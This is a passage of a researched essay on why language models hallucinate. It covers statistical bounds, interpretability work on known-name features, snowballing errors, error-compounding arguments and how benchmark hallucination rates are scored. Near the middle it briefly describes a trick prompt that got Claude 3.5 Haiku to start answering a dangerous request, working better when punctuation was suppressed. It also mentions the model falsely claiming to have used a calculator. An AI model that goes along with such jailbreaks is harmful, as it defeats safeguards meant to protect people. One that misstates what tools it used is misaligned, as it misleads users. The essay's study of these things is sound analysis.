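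The supplement also shows that the bound can't be much higher. A model that memorises every answer it has seen and otherwise guesses evenly is perfectly calibrated. Its error rate is about 364/365 of the singleton rate. If it said "I don't know" instead of guessing, it would make no errors, but its δ would rise to about 0.2. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a well-behaved finished model to be poorly calibrated in this sense.

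Country capitals recur throughout the training text, so their singleton rate is about zero and the bound sets no minimum error rate for them. Models do rarely get capitals wrong, but the bound doesn't guarantee this. The theorem assumes error-free text, so it doesn't cover mistakes that models learn from people, such as the common one of naming Sydney as Australia's capital.

Theorem 3 also assumes that people ask questions in the same proportions as the training text answers them. Kalai and colleagues admit that this is unrealistic and say error rates may be even higher when the assumption doesn't hold. Error rates could also be lower, for instance for someone who only asks about celebrities.

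### Experiments with facts seen once

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the prediction on models small enough to control completely. They trained bigram models, which choose each item using only the one before it, on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the share of records that appeared only once rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose in a nearly straight line from about 0 to about 50%. This result is consistent with the bound because the models became less calibrated as the share rose, and only a perfectly calibrated model would have had to reach about 100%.

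If calibration forces errors, deliberately making a model overconfident about some true statements should reduce them. Researchers tested this by fine-tuning older language models, versions of T5 and GPT-2, on 10,000 invented biographies. In the smallest T5 model, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training reduced hallucinations by about 40%. For GPT-2, repetition helped only at the start of training, reducing hallucinations by 8 to 10%, and late repetition made them worse.

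The 40% figure applies to biographies the model wrote freely. When Miao and Kearns asked it directly for a named person's details, such as a birthday, the error rate stayed roughly where it had been before the repetition, while ordinary training continued to lower it. The repetition seems to have made the model write more about facts it had already learned well, which doesn't help a user asking about a person it has learned little about.

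### Facts that recur and still go wrong

Invented scholarly references were among the best-known hallucinations, but rarity in the training text doesn't seem to explain them. Authors and publishers want people to find their work, so most titles appear on several web pages. Kalai and Vempala concluded that there is no statistical reason for pretraining to cause invented references.

*Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) suggests how much repetition a model may need. The study had GPT-4.1 recommend computer science papers and found that it reproduced the details almost word for word only for papers with more than about 1,000 citations. The instructions effectively ruled out "I don't know", so the model probably invented more than it would have in ordinary use. Citation counts are also a reasonable but imperfect stand-in for how often a paper appears in the training text. *Dreaming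 Up Authors* (2026) found that they correlate with Google search hits and with how often a paper's title appears in a large searchable text collection.

Theorem 1 applies whatever makes the is-it-valid problem hard, and a fact missing from the text is only one possible reason. Kalai and colleagues attribute some errors to poor models instead. Their clearest example is the trigram model, an older kind of language model that predicts each word from the two before it. It has to complete both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" or "his mind". Both end in "out of", so it will be wrong at least half the time, even if both sentences appear in the training text a million times.

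In modern networks, these errors may come from limited memory. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, treat recalling random facts as testing whether a statement belongs to a stored set. Their setting is even easier for the model than Kalai and Vempala's, because the training data contains every true fact and anything else counts as false. They prove that a model with limited memory still does best by giving high confidence to all the facts and some falsehoods. Forgetting some facts, or being unsure about all of them, would use the same memory less effectively.

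By Guo and Li's formula, a model that accepts every true statement and a share ε of the false ones needs log₂(1/ε) bits of memory per fact when true statements are rare. With 6.6 bits, it accepts 1% of false statements, which is between three and four wrong birthdays per person. Reducing that share to 0.1% takes about 10 bits. Guo and Li found the same pattern of errors in small networks trained on random strings and in larger models fine-tuned on the ISBNs of real books. If they are right, a model can invent a reference even after seeing the real one several times, and it can be confident about the invention, which calibrated guessing doesn't explain.

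How common a thing is in the world can be a poor guide to how often text states a fact about it. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) asked models for the codes that SNOMED CT, a medical terminology, gives to diagnoses and other clinical concepts. It estimated how common each concept is from 100,000 hospital discharge summaries. The correlation between how common a concept was and whether models invented a code for it was only −0.04, close to zero. Rarity in text could still explain these errors, because hospital records are mostly private and a common illness can have a code that few web pages print. The relevant measure is how many statements link the illness to its code.

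### Disputed assumptions

Theorem 3 assumes that unseen answers follow no pattern. This is nearly true for birthdays, although a woman called Noelle is probably more likely than most to have been born in December. The assumption is much less accurate for science, where existing knowledge makes some untested claims more plausible than others.

In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) object to the corresponding assumption in the 2024 framework that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Because false statements vastly outnumber true ones, this assumption would give a model almost no chance of ever stating a new truth, which is hard to accept now that models have contributed to new mathematics.

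If each promising candidate has a probability between α and β of being true, the expected ratio of discoveries to errors among those a model proposes lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If every candidate has an even chance of being true, the model will on average make one false claim for each discovery.

In their experiments, models proposed chemical formulas with specified properties and changes to DNA sequences that would produce a target activity. Models trained on data with a higher singleton rate, the share of facts seen once, made more correct new proposals. A high singleton rate can therefore accompany useful generalization as well as errors. It indicates how many facts are missing from the text, and whether a model can say anything true about those facts depends on whether they have structure. The objection doesn't affect Theorem 1, which assumes nothing about which unseen statements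 are true.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that within the 2024 framework, giving up calibration isn't enough for a model to avoid hallucinating. If a model gives any probability to statements outside its training text, some of that probability will almost certainly go to false ones, and usually nearly all of it will. Most of it goes to falsehoods when the model spreads it widely, because truths are rare, and a model that puts it all on one statement has no basis for picking a true one. Only a model that never goes beyond its training text avoids this problem.

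This result is stronger than Kalai and Vempala's, but it depends heavily on how the framework defines truth. Das and Srivastava explain that it treats anything the source of the training text might contain as a fact and everything else as a hallucination. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a person's correct birthday would count as a hallucination if Wikipedia didn't give it. They also suggest that feedback on a model's outputs could reduce errors even if the model continued to produce new statements.

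### Is hallucination inevitable?

Despite the title of their paper, Kalai and Vempala write that their result should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) use computability theory to argue that it is.

One proof uses a formal world in which every question has exactly one correct answer, and a model hallucinates if it ever gives a different one. The model can be any program that always halts with an output, and it can train on as many correct examples as we like. We can number all the models in a given class as model 0, model 1, model 2 and so on, counting each stage of training as a separate model, and number the questions in the same way. We then choose the correct answers so that the answer to question 0 differs from model 0's answer, the answer to question 1 differs from model 1's, and so on, which makes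 every model on the list wrong about at least one question. If we instead make the correct answer to question i differ from the answers of all the models from 0 to i, every model is wrong about infinitely many questions.

The argument is valid, but the correct answers are chosen to contradict the models. It proves that every model fails on some possible set of correct answers, whereas we want to know how a model does on the actual ones. Xu and colleagues reply that the formal world is part of the real world. That doesn't help much with birthdays, because a finite table could hold the birthday of everyone alive, and the proof doesn't imply that any entry would be wrong. The argument is more relevant to a model that is supposed to solve every computable problem, and Xu and colleagues give examples of tasks too hard for any fast program, such as listing all strings of a given length. They also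 accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their general theorem doesn't apply to models that can consult outside knowledge.

In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept the proof but deny that it matters in practice, since infinitely many errors can have a tiny total probability. For example, if someone picks the number 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8 and so on, infinitely many numbers are above 20, but the chance of picking any of them is about one in a million. They prove that with enough correct training data, the probability of a hallucination can be as small as we like, whatever the correct answers are.

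The program in Suzuki and colleagues' proof memorises questions with their answers and returns an empty string for any question it hasn't seen. To work in every case, it needs more training examples than there are questions of ordinary length. With 26 letters and a space, there are more than 10^28 strings of 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that the number of examples can be huge, and they describe the program as a tool for the proof, without recommending it for practical use. I think they succeed in showing that when hallucinations are a practical problem, the cause is the data or the algorithm and not the diagonal argument.

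Their result is also compatible with the singleton bound. If the training text covered nearly every question people ask, the singleton rate and the bound would both be close to zero. Collecting more text is unlikely to achieve this on its own for birthdays. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many kinds of data, a constant share of the items appears exactly once however large the collection becomes.

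*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) objects that the reply from Suzuki and colleagues depends on future questions resembling past ones. It argues that in an open world, no finite past experience can guarantee that a person or a model will always answer correctly. This is true. For example, no training text from this year contains the birthday of someone who will be born next year. But the argument only rules out a model that answers every question correctly. A model can also abstain when it is uncertain, as Kalai and colleagues note in OpenAI's summary of their work.

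## How a false answer forms inside a model and spreads

The singleton rate doesn't show what happens inside a model when it writes a particular wrong date. Researchers can study this directly in models whose hidden states they can read and change. Most results so far come from small models.

### Do models wander?

A language model's path through latent space is the series of hidden states it computes, layer by layer and token by token. In *Latent Trajectory Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Dong and Li (2025) recorded these series in 1,080 runs and found that the hidden states in a run usually fell into two to five clusters. Runs with clearer clusters tended to produce more predictable and coherent text. But this is evidence only about fluency, and a sentence like "He was born on 3 July" is just as fluent when it is false.

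Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *From Noise to Narrative*, do write of "conceptual wandering", but they mean something more specific. They used sparse autoencoders, small extra networks that rewrite a hidden state x as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

x ≈ Σ_i f_i d_i + b

Each d_i is a fixed direction, b is a constant, and f_i measures how active direction i is. Nearly all the f_i are zero for any one input. Researchers call the f_i features, and many of them are each active on one recognizable kind of input, such as pictures of a certain animal.

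Suresh and colleagues gave 1.3 million images of pure random noise to CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, and built a dictionary of features from the resulting hidden states. Many of these features responded to one kind of real photograph, although the dictionary was built without any photographs. In a small language model, scrambling the word order of a text increased the number of active features by as many as 81 on average, with the largest increase in the middle layers. Even with less to recognize, both models computed as if the input had plenty of content, using coherent features that depended little on the input.

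In the next experiment, Gemma 2B, a small Google model, summarized 1,006 articles, and a second model scored how far each summary departed from its article. Suresh and colleagues used the features active while Gemma read an article to predict whether its summary would score above or below the median. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Turning off ten of the 16,384 features lowered the average score of the worst 252 summaries from 0.91 to 0.72, on a scale where 1 is the most unfaithful.

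This concerns faithfulness to an article, and applying it to birthdays is a stretch. The experiments with noise or scrambled text don't test what happens when a question is clear, such as "When was he born?", but the model lacks the answer.

### Where true and false answers separate

Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, compared true and false answers to the same prompt. The study took 61 prompts and sampled 20 completions of each from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, at temperature 0.7. For 27 of the prompts, the model gave at least two true and at least two false completions. A model this small gets even capitals wrong:

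| Capital of | True | False | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 17 | 0 | 3 |
| Kazakhstan | 13 | 4 | 3 |
| Ivory Coast | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Myanmar | 3 | 17 | 0 |
| Tanzania | 2 | 15 | 3 |

The capital of Myanmar is Naypyidaw, but a typical false answer was Yangon, the capital until the mid-2000s and still the largest city. The model can produce the name Naypyidaw, so it has stored something about it, but it gives Yangon more probability.

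Akarlar analysed when true and false runs of the same prompt separate. In 23 of 25 prompts they separated at the first generated token, and none showed a gradual drift, which counts against the idea that a model starts out accurate and slowly goes wrong. The early split is less surprising than it sounds, because all runs of a prompt have the same input, and therefore identical hidden states, until the first token is sampled. The Myanmar prompt, for example, ends with "is a city called", so the model writes the name next. Once one run contains "Yangon" and another "Naypyidaw", the network is processing different inputs.

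Akarlar tested whether changing a model's hidden state partway through a run could make a true answer false, or a false one true. Copying the state at one layer from a false run into a true run of the same prompt made the answer wrong in 87.5% of trials at the most effective layer. Copying in the other direction corrected at most 33.3% of false runs, while sampling these prompts again, without copying, gave true answers 10.4% of the time. Akarlar concludes that a false answer is like a basin, easy to enter and hard to leave.

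I consider both percentages rough. Each comes from 24 trials on eight prompts and is the best result from 28 layers. Averaged over the layers, the rates were 68.5% and 16.0%. The same repair, at layer 20 and the first generated token, worked in 12.5%, 20.8% and 29.2% of trials in three parts of the study. Akarlar also grades answers by searching for expected strings, and for one question about a US president, all 20 completions counted as neither true nor false.

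The comparison between spoiling and repairing is also limited because all the controls are for repairs. Akarlar doesn't report what happens when a true run receives a hidden state from an unrelated prompt. Since the model rarely answered these eight prompts correctly, almost any disturbance might have made a true run end in a falsehood.

Akarlar counts another 13 prompts as always producing a falsehood, though the full results show that four of them did so in 19 of 20 runs rather than all 20. Twelve were about things that don't exist, such as the "Treaty of Borgovia", and the last assumed that Shakespeare wrote *Don Quixote*. Nearly every possible draw for these prompts was false, so the fault was in the distribution rather than the draw, and sampling again would almost always have produced another falsehood. The grading recorded only that the answers were false, so their details may still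 have varied from one run to the next, as invented birthdays do.

Before the model had sampled any of its answer, a linear formula could also predict from the hidden state at the end of the prompt how often each prompt would give false answers, with a correlation of 0.78. But within a single category, such as prompts about invented things, the correlation was about zero or too weak to be sure of. The formula apparently distinguished between categories of question but couldn't predict which questions within a category the model would get wrong.

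### Regions of false answers

*Hallucination Basins* (Cherukuri and Varshney, 2026) defines a basin mathematically. The reference state of each layer is the average of the hidden states the model computes there for uninformative prompts such as "The" or "Hello". A basin is the set of states within some distance r of the reference state. If every later layer multiplies that distance by at most some α below 1, the distance after m layers is at most α^m r. With α = 0.8, ten layers reduce this limit to about a tenth of r. States that began with different questions end up almost the same, so the model would give much the same birthday whoever the question was about.

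The argument requires α to be below 1, but the proof of this isn't convincing. The proof defines α as L(1 + A + F), where L measures how much a layer's normalization step shrinks differences, and A and F measure how much its other parts can stretch them. Cherukuri and Varshney assume that L is below 1 and say they can then choose a basin size that keeps α below 1 too. But with L = 0.8 and A = F = 0.2, α is 1.12, and the states move apart.

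Their measurements don't depend on the proof. They tested how well true and false answers can be told apart by how far each answer's hidden state is from the average for true answers and the average for false ones. The score is the probability that the method ranks a random false answer as more suspicious than a random true one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Short factual questions | Summaries | Common misconceptions |
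|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.70 | not tested | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | not tested | 0.94 |

In the four smallest models, the hidden states of false answers to short factual questions occupy a fairly distinct region, while those of true and false summaries overlap heavily. Misconceptions fall in between. Cherukuri and Varshney explain that a misconception is a confident memory like any other, so its hidden state looks like that of a true answer. An example would be a model that has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

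The explanation fails for the two larger models, which show the opposite pattern. They were tested on fewer examples, so the reversal may disappear with more, but the theory doesn't predict it. Some of the high scores are also suspicious. On a test that requires combining several facts, Llama 3.2 1B scored a perfect 1.00 at its first layer, which has done hardly any processing. I suspect the test's false answers differ from its true ones in some superficial way, such as length.

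In another experiment, which used only five prompts, pushing hidden states toward the false region made false answers more likely. The evidence suggests that false answers often leave a trace in the hidden states and that this trace depends on the task and the model, but nobody has found a single region that contains all hallucinations.

### Signals for known and unknown names

There is better evidence for a narrower signal, which indicates whether a model has facts stored about a name. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and asked Gemma 2 models for facts about each. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Then they looked for sparse-autoencoder features that were active on one group and not the other. The score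 for a known-name feature was

(share of known names on which it is active) − (share of unknown names on which it is active)

Some features separated known names from unknown ones almost perfectly, and the best ones worked for all four kinds of name. In the question "When was the player LeBron James born?", a known-name feature is active on the name. If the question is about the made-up player Wilson Brown, an unknown-name feature is active instead. It is also active on the misspelled name "Michael Joordan".

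These features affect the answers. On 100 questions about unknown names, strengthening the unknown-name feature made the smallest Gemma 2 chat model decline to answer almost every time, and removing that feature's direction from the weights made it decline much less often. Strengthening the known-name feature made it invent details about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in two larger models, and the interventions were large, with an added vector about twice as long as the hidden state.

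Ferrando and colleagues found the features in a model that had only been pretrained, yet the same features control when the chat model declines to answer. Pretraining therefore seems to produce the signal as a by-product, and post-training connects it to "I don't know". They also found that the unknown-name feature works partly by reducing how much certain components of the network attend to the name. These components normally copy facts from the name's position to the position where the answer will come.

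In 2025, Anthropic reported a similar circuit in its commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku in the Transformer Circuits Thread, its online research journal. Without the chat format, the model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When asked the same thing in the chat format, it apologized and wrote that it had no definite record of him. The researchers traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default when a person asks the chatbot a question. A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan activates known-name features, which suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

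The model therefore declines to answer by default, unless something suppresses the refusal. To test the circuit, Anthropic's researchers strengthened the known-name features in the question about Batkin, and the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Unexpectedly, strengthening the unknown-name features didn't make the model decline the question about Jordan, and the researchers needed large changes to get any interesting effect. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

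### When the name is familiar and the fact is missing

The signal concerns the name, so it can mark the name as known even when the model lacks the fact the question asks for. Ferrando and colleagues count a name as known once the model gets two facts about it right, whatever else the model lacks.

Anthropic's researchers found an example of this gap in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked it to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. When they asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it declined to answer. Karpathy's name activated some of the known-name features, though more weakly than Michael Jordan's did, and these suppressed the "can't answer" features. The model then produced a plausible title from the right field. When the researchers turned the known-name features down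 far enough, it declined to answer the Karpathy question too.

When a known-name signal is active but the model hasn't learned the requested fact, the signal suppresses the refusal without supplying an answer. The rest of the network still produces one, and what it has learned about the person makes that answer more plausible. This could explain why DeepSeek-V3 gave an answer when Kalai and colleagues asked for Adam Kalai's birthday. His name appears on many papers, but his birthday is rarely in print, so the name may have been familiar enough to suppress "I don't know". This is only a guess, because the researchers used the model through its app and couldn't see its hidden states.

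Asking a chatbot about a person with a moderately familiar name may then be riskier than asking about a complete unknown, because the chatbot is more likely to decline to answer about the unknown. This doesn't contradict the singleton rate, which counts facts rather than names and concerns models that have only been pretrained.

A model can also have all the facts it needs and still use the wrong ones. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, gave models a description that fitted two scientists, added a fact that ruled one out, and asked which of the two was meant. For example, a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" can't be Einstein, so the answer must be Enrico Fermi. On 2,925 such questions, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight set-ups of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models with web search turned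 off. The models made many of these errors even though they answered correctly when asked about the deciding fact separately.

Hu and colleagues suggest that a strong association in the training text, such as the one between relativity and Einstein, outweighs the word "not" in a prompt. Their theorem for this assumes that the rest of the prompt doesn't change the balance between the two candidate answers, which is nearly what they want to show. The behaviour itself is well documented, and it means that a model can fail on a question even though it passes a test of every fact the question involves.

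### How one error leads to others

After a model writes "He was born on 3 July", the date becomes part of the text it uses to predict what comes next. It may then write that he is a Cancer and celebrates his birthday in summer. If the man was born in autumn, all these statements are false, even though they are consistent with each other. Agreement within a single answer is therefore poor evidence that the answer is true.

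Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, tested whether this leads models to write falsehoods they would otherwise reject. They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4, the leading models at the time, three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. One set asked whether a number is prime. The others asked whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. More than 95% of the answers began with "Yes" or "No", before any reasoning. GPT-4 answered that 9677 isn't prime, then explained that it equals 13 × 745. In a separate conversation, it correctly answered that 13 isn't a factor of 9677.

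Across the three sets, ChatGPT recognized 67% of its own false explanations when it saw them separately, and GPT-4 recognized 87%. In these cases, the models didn't lack the knowledge to reject the claim. They had already written "No", and a false factorization was the text that fitted it. (Anthropic's researchers saw something similar when Claude 3.5 Haiku claimed to have used a calculator it didn't have. The number it gave was apparently a guess.)

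Random sampling played little part in these errors, because Zhang and colleagues used greedy decoding, and results at temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9 were about as bad. They attribute the first error to the limited computation a model can do before its first token. A network has a fixed number of layers, and checking whether a large number is prime takes many steps. When they asked the models to think step by step, the errors on the senator questions disappeared and those on primes fell to 10% or less. Most of the remaining errors still snowballed.

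The accuracy figures from this experiment, 40% for ChatGPT and 17% for GPT-4, are less informative than they seem because every question in a set has the same right answer. A model that tends to say "No" to all questions about primes gets them all wrong. The share of false explanations that the models could recognize is more informative. The experiment is also old, and newer models that write out their reasoning first no longer have to commit to an answer in the first token, though a mistake early in the reasoning can presumably still spread.

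### Does accuracy fall exponentially with length?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, argues that errors make any model that writes token by token unreliable over long answers. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. Then the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

With e = 0.01, LeCun's formula gives 37% at 100 tokens and 0.7% at 500. The formula holds "assuming independence of errors", according to his slides, as quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, reports that LeCun called this a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

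The formula is correct if the error probability is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error. Miranda (2026) lists these assumptions in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*. They are easier to test than the formula itself, because a long correct answer doesn't refute the formula if e is very small. For example, a model that gets half of its 5,000-token answers right would need an e of about 0.00014.

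The error probability clearly isn't constant. After "He was born on 3", the word "July" is a guess, but the comma or full stop after it is nearly certain. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, propose using two rates, one for k key tokens such as facts and logical connectives, and a much lower one for the rest:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend on distant context. If a 500-token text has 45 of these key tokens, each with a 1% chance of error, and the other tokens are always right, the whole text has a 64% chance of being correct, compared with 0.7% if every token had that error rate. But if the share of key tokens stays at 9%, accuracy still falls exponentially with length, only about eleven times more slowly, and would be about 1% at 5,000 tokens. They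 get a slower decline by assuming that the share shrinks as texts get longer. They admit that nobody has measured all the parts of their formula on one test.

The snowballing experiments show that errors aren't independent, since one error makes others more likely. For the same average error rate, this means that more answers contain no errors. Suppose that one token in 100 is wrong on average. If the errors are independent, 37% of 100-token answers have none. If they come in runs of ten, about 90% have none, but the answers that do go wrong contain many errors.

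The assumption that models never recover is the least plausible for current models. A comment on the LessWrong post *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, which Arbuzov and colleagues attribute to the writer Gwern, points out that a model reasoning in writing can reach a wrong answer and then correct it. The probability of error then rises and falls again, which LeCun's formula doesn't allow. In the snowballing experiments, even GPT-4 occasionally admitted a mistake. One of Akarlar's prompts began "Since the Amazon River flows through Europe", and in some runs the small Qwen model continued for a few words and then wrote that the river doesn't flow through Europe.

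Anthropic's researchers found that the timing of a model's correction can depend on grammar. A trick prompt got Claude 3.5 Haiku to begin answering a dangerous request. The model finished the sentence, then began the next one with "However" and refused. The trick worked somewhat better when the prompt asked it to write without punctuation, apparently because there was no new sentence in which to start refusing.

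Miranda suggests a model with two states, on track and off track. If a model on track goes off with probability e at each token, and a model off track recovers with probability r, the probability of being on track after n tokens is

r/(e + r) + [e/(e + r)] × (1 − e − r)^n

With e = 0.01 and r = 0.1, this levels off at 91% as the answer gets longer. If r is 0, the formula reduces to LeCun's. Miranda proposes to test which version fits systems where a checker rejects bad steps and the model retries, but hasn't published results.

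Recovering from an earlier error can help a reader who needs only the last line of a calculation. It helps less in a biography, because an accurate fifth paragraph is no use to a reader who copies a false birthday from the second. The model also has little chance to detect an error in an obscure fact like this, since nothing later in the text conflicts with the date.

Something like LeCun's formula does hold for a list of separate facts, with facts in place of tokens. If a model gives 20 people's birthdays and each has a 90% chance of being right, the whole list is right only 12% of the time, but on average 18 of the 20 dates are correct. A long answer is more likely to contain an error somewhere, but its length alone doesn't make each claim less reliable.

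### Pictures between two kinds of picture

A diffusion model can also produce something that none of its training pictures contain, by blending two kinds that it should have kept apart. Suppose each training picture is a single pixel, either black (−1) or white (+1), and both are equally common. Training adds random noise with standard deviation σ, and the network learns to estimate the original pixel from the noisy value x. The estimate with the smallest average squared error is

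tanh(x/σ²)

which is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to +1. When there is a lot of noise, the curve is gentle, and a value near the middle gives an estimate near grey. That is a reasonable compromise, since the pixel could be either colour. As the sampler removes the noise, σ shrinks and the curve turns into a sharp step, which pushes every value to black or white.

A neural network may not reproduce the step exactly, because it tends to learn smoother curves. At σ = 0.1, the correct curve has a slope of 100 at its midpoint and gives an estimate of 0.96 for x = 0.02, which is almost white. If the network learned a slope of only 10, its estimate would be 0.2, a mid-grey. A few samples could then finish as grey pixels, although the training data has none.

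Researchers call a cluster of similar training examples a mode, so this fault is called mode interpolation. It might explain some of the six-fingered hands that image generators became known for, since a blend of two finger positions can contain an extra finger. It is harder to confirm in real photographs, where the modes aren't as easy to identify.

Sampling always returns a whole token from the vocabulary, so a language model can't write a word halfway between "June" and "July". But it can still combine pieces of text that don't belong together, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it paired Karpathy's name with the title of someone else's paper.

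## Measuring how often a model states something false

Published error rates are easy to misread, even when they are accurate. On a current test of factual knowledge, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has a "hallucination rate" of about 57%, compared with 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Yet Fable gets only about 12% of the questions wrong and gives more correct answers than any other model.

### What goes into an error rate

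An error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of chances to make one, so whoever measures it has to decide what counts as an error and what counts as a chance. If a biography contains 25 checkable claims and two are false, its error rate is 8% when each claim counts separately and 100% when the whole biography has to be right. Counting claims separately also lets a model lower its error rate by adding easy claims, such as that the person was born in Europe, without correcting the false ones. Many tests avoid this by asking short questions with one answer each. OpenAI's SimpleQA has 4,326 such questions, including one about the years in which the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president.

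A hallucination rate also depends on what the answers are checked against. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, gives a rate of 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash on a summarization leaderboard. That rate measures faithfulness to a source document and can't be used to estimate how often the same model invents facts such as people's birthdays.

The grader is usually another language model, which compares each answer with a reference answer. Kalai and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to grade SimpleQA, and warn that such graders sometimes accept long wrong answers, even in mathematics. A grader's mistakes matter more as models improve. If a model is right 99% of the time and the grader wrongly fails 2% of its right answers, the measured error rate is about 3%, three times the true rate. Where grading involves judgement, a grading model may also favour its own answers. *The shelf life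 of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) reports that this bias has become stronger since researchers first described it.

A test without web search measures what a model has stored, while a test with search measures the whole product. The results can be very different for an obscure birthday, which a model may not have stored but may find on the first page it opens. Someone who uses a chatbot with search therefore learns fairly little from a test without search.

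Error rates also depend on which questions the testers choose. Suppose a model gets 12 of 100 questions wrong, and the testers then drop 40 questions that every model now gets right. The model's error rate rises from 12% to 20%, because it still makes 12 errors but on only 60 questions. Using more questions measures the rate more precisely. With 100 questions, a measured rate of 12% is compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 20%, but with 6,000 the range narrows to between 11% and 13%.

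Many published rates describe models that few people still use. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 published evaluations of language models and found that the median model was 474 days old when the evaluation appeared online. Of the evaluations published in 2026, 69% tested models that were at least a year old. In *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, Turner (2026) gives the example of an April 2026 paper that tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and reported that doctoral students outperformed generative AI on some kinds of exam question.

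### The same answers scored three ways

AA-Omniscience, a test of models' stored knowledge run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, shows how much the measured rate of false statements depends on abstentions and on the denominator. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced the test with 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. The current version, described in *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), leaves out questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it than on the original.

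For every 100 questions, let C be the number of correct answers, W the number of wrong ones, P the number of partial answers and N the number of questions the model declined. The test then reports

accuracy = C

net score = C − W

hallucination rate = W / (W + P + N)

Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest setting, has an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, so it gives 79 − 67 = 12 wrong answers per 100 questions. That leaves 9 questions that it declined or answered in part. The hallucination rate ignores the 79 correct answers and divides the 12 wrong ones by the remaining 21 questions, which gives 57%. (Because the published scores are whole numbers, the exact rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.)

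Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy must be between about 45% and 66%. Voss reports the lower limit, and the upper limit follows from the model's net score, which can't exceed the third-placed entry's 64.

| Per 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 79 | 45 to 66 |
| Wrong | 12 | about 2 |
| Declined or partial | 9 | 33 to 53 |
| Hallucination rate | 57% | 4% |
| Share correct among full answers | 87% | 95 to 98% |

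Voss's article states that Gemini 4 Carbon "hallucinates 4.2% of the time", but the model gives a wrong answer to only about 2% of the questions. The 4.2% is its hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't answer correctly. This rate is the relevant figure for the obscure birthday, where the model probably lacks the date and the user wants to know whether it will make one up. Accuracy is more informative for country capitals.

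Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Fable suits someone who will check every answer, such as a researcher looking for leads, because it produces more correct answers. Carbon suits someone who will act on answers without checking them and can accept that it leaves a third to a half of the questions without a full answer. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, Fable is better. Carbon becomes better once the harm is somewhere between 1.2 and 3.5 times the good, depending on Carbon's exact accuracy. In mid-November, though, Voss described Carbon as unreleased.

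The hallucination rate is a poor way to rank models on its own. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model by current standards, has the third-lowest rate on the test, at 8%. A model's rate can also get worse as it learns. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 40, so its rate is 10 out of 50, or 20%. If it then learns the answers to 35 of the questions it had declined, it still gets 10 wrong but declines only 5, so its rate rises to 10 out of 15, or 67%.

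In November 2025, the best net score was only slightly above 0, and all but three models gave more wrong answers than correct ones. A net score of 67 on a harder set of questions is a large improvement in a year. Leaked questions are unlikely to explain it. Artificial Analysis published 600 of the original questions and kept the rest private, and across 86 models in October 2026, scores on the two sets differed by only 0.2 points on average. The overall ranking may mislead someone with a specialised use, because different models led in different fields when the test began.

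### Why accuracy rewards guessing

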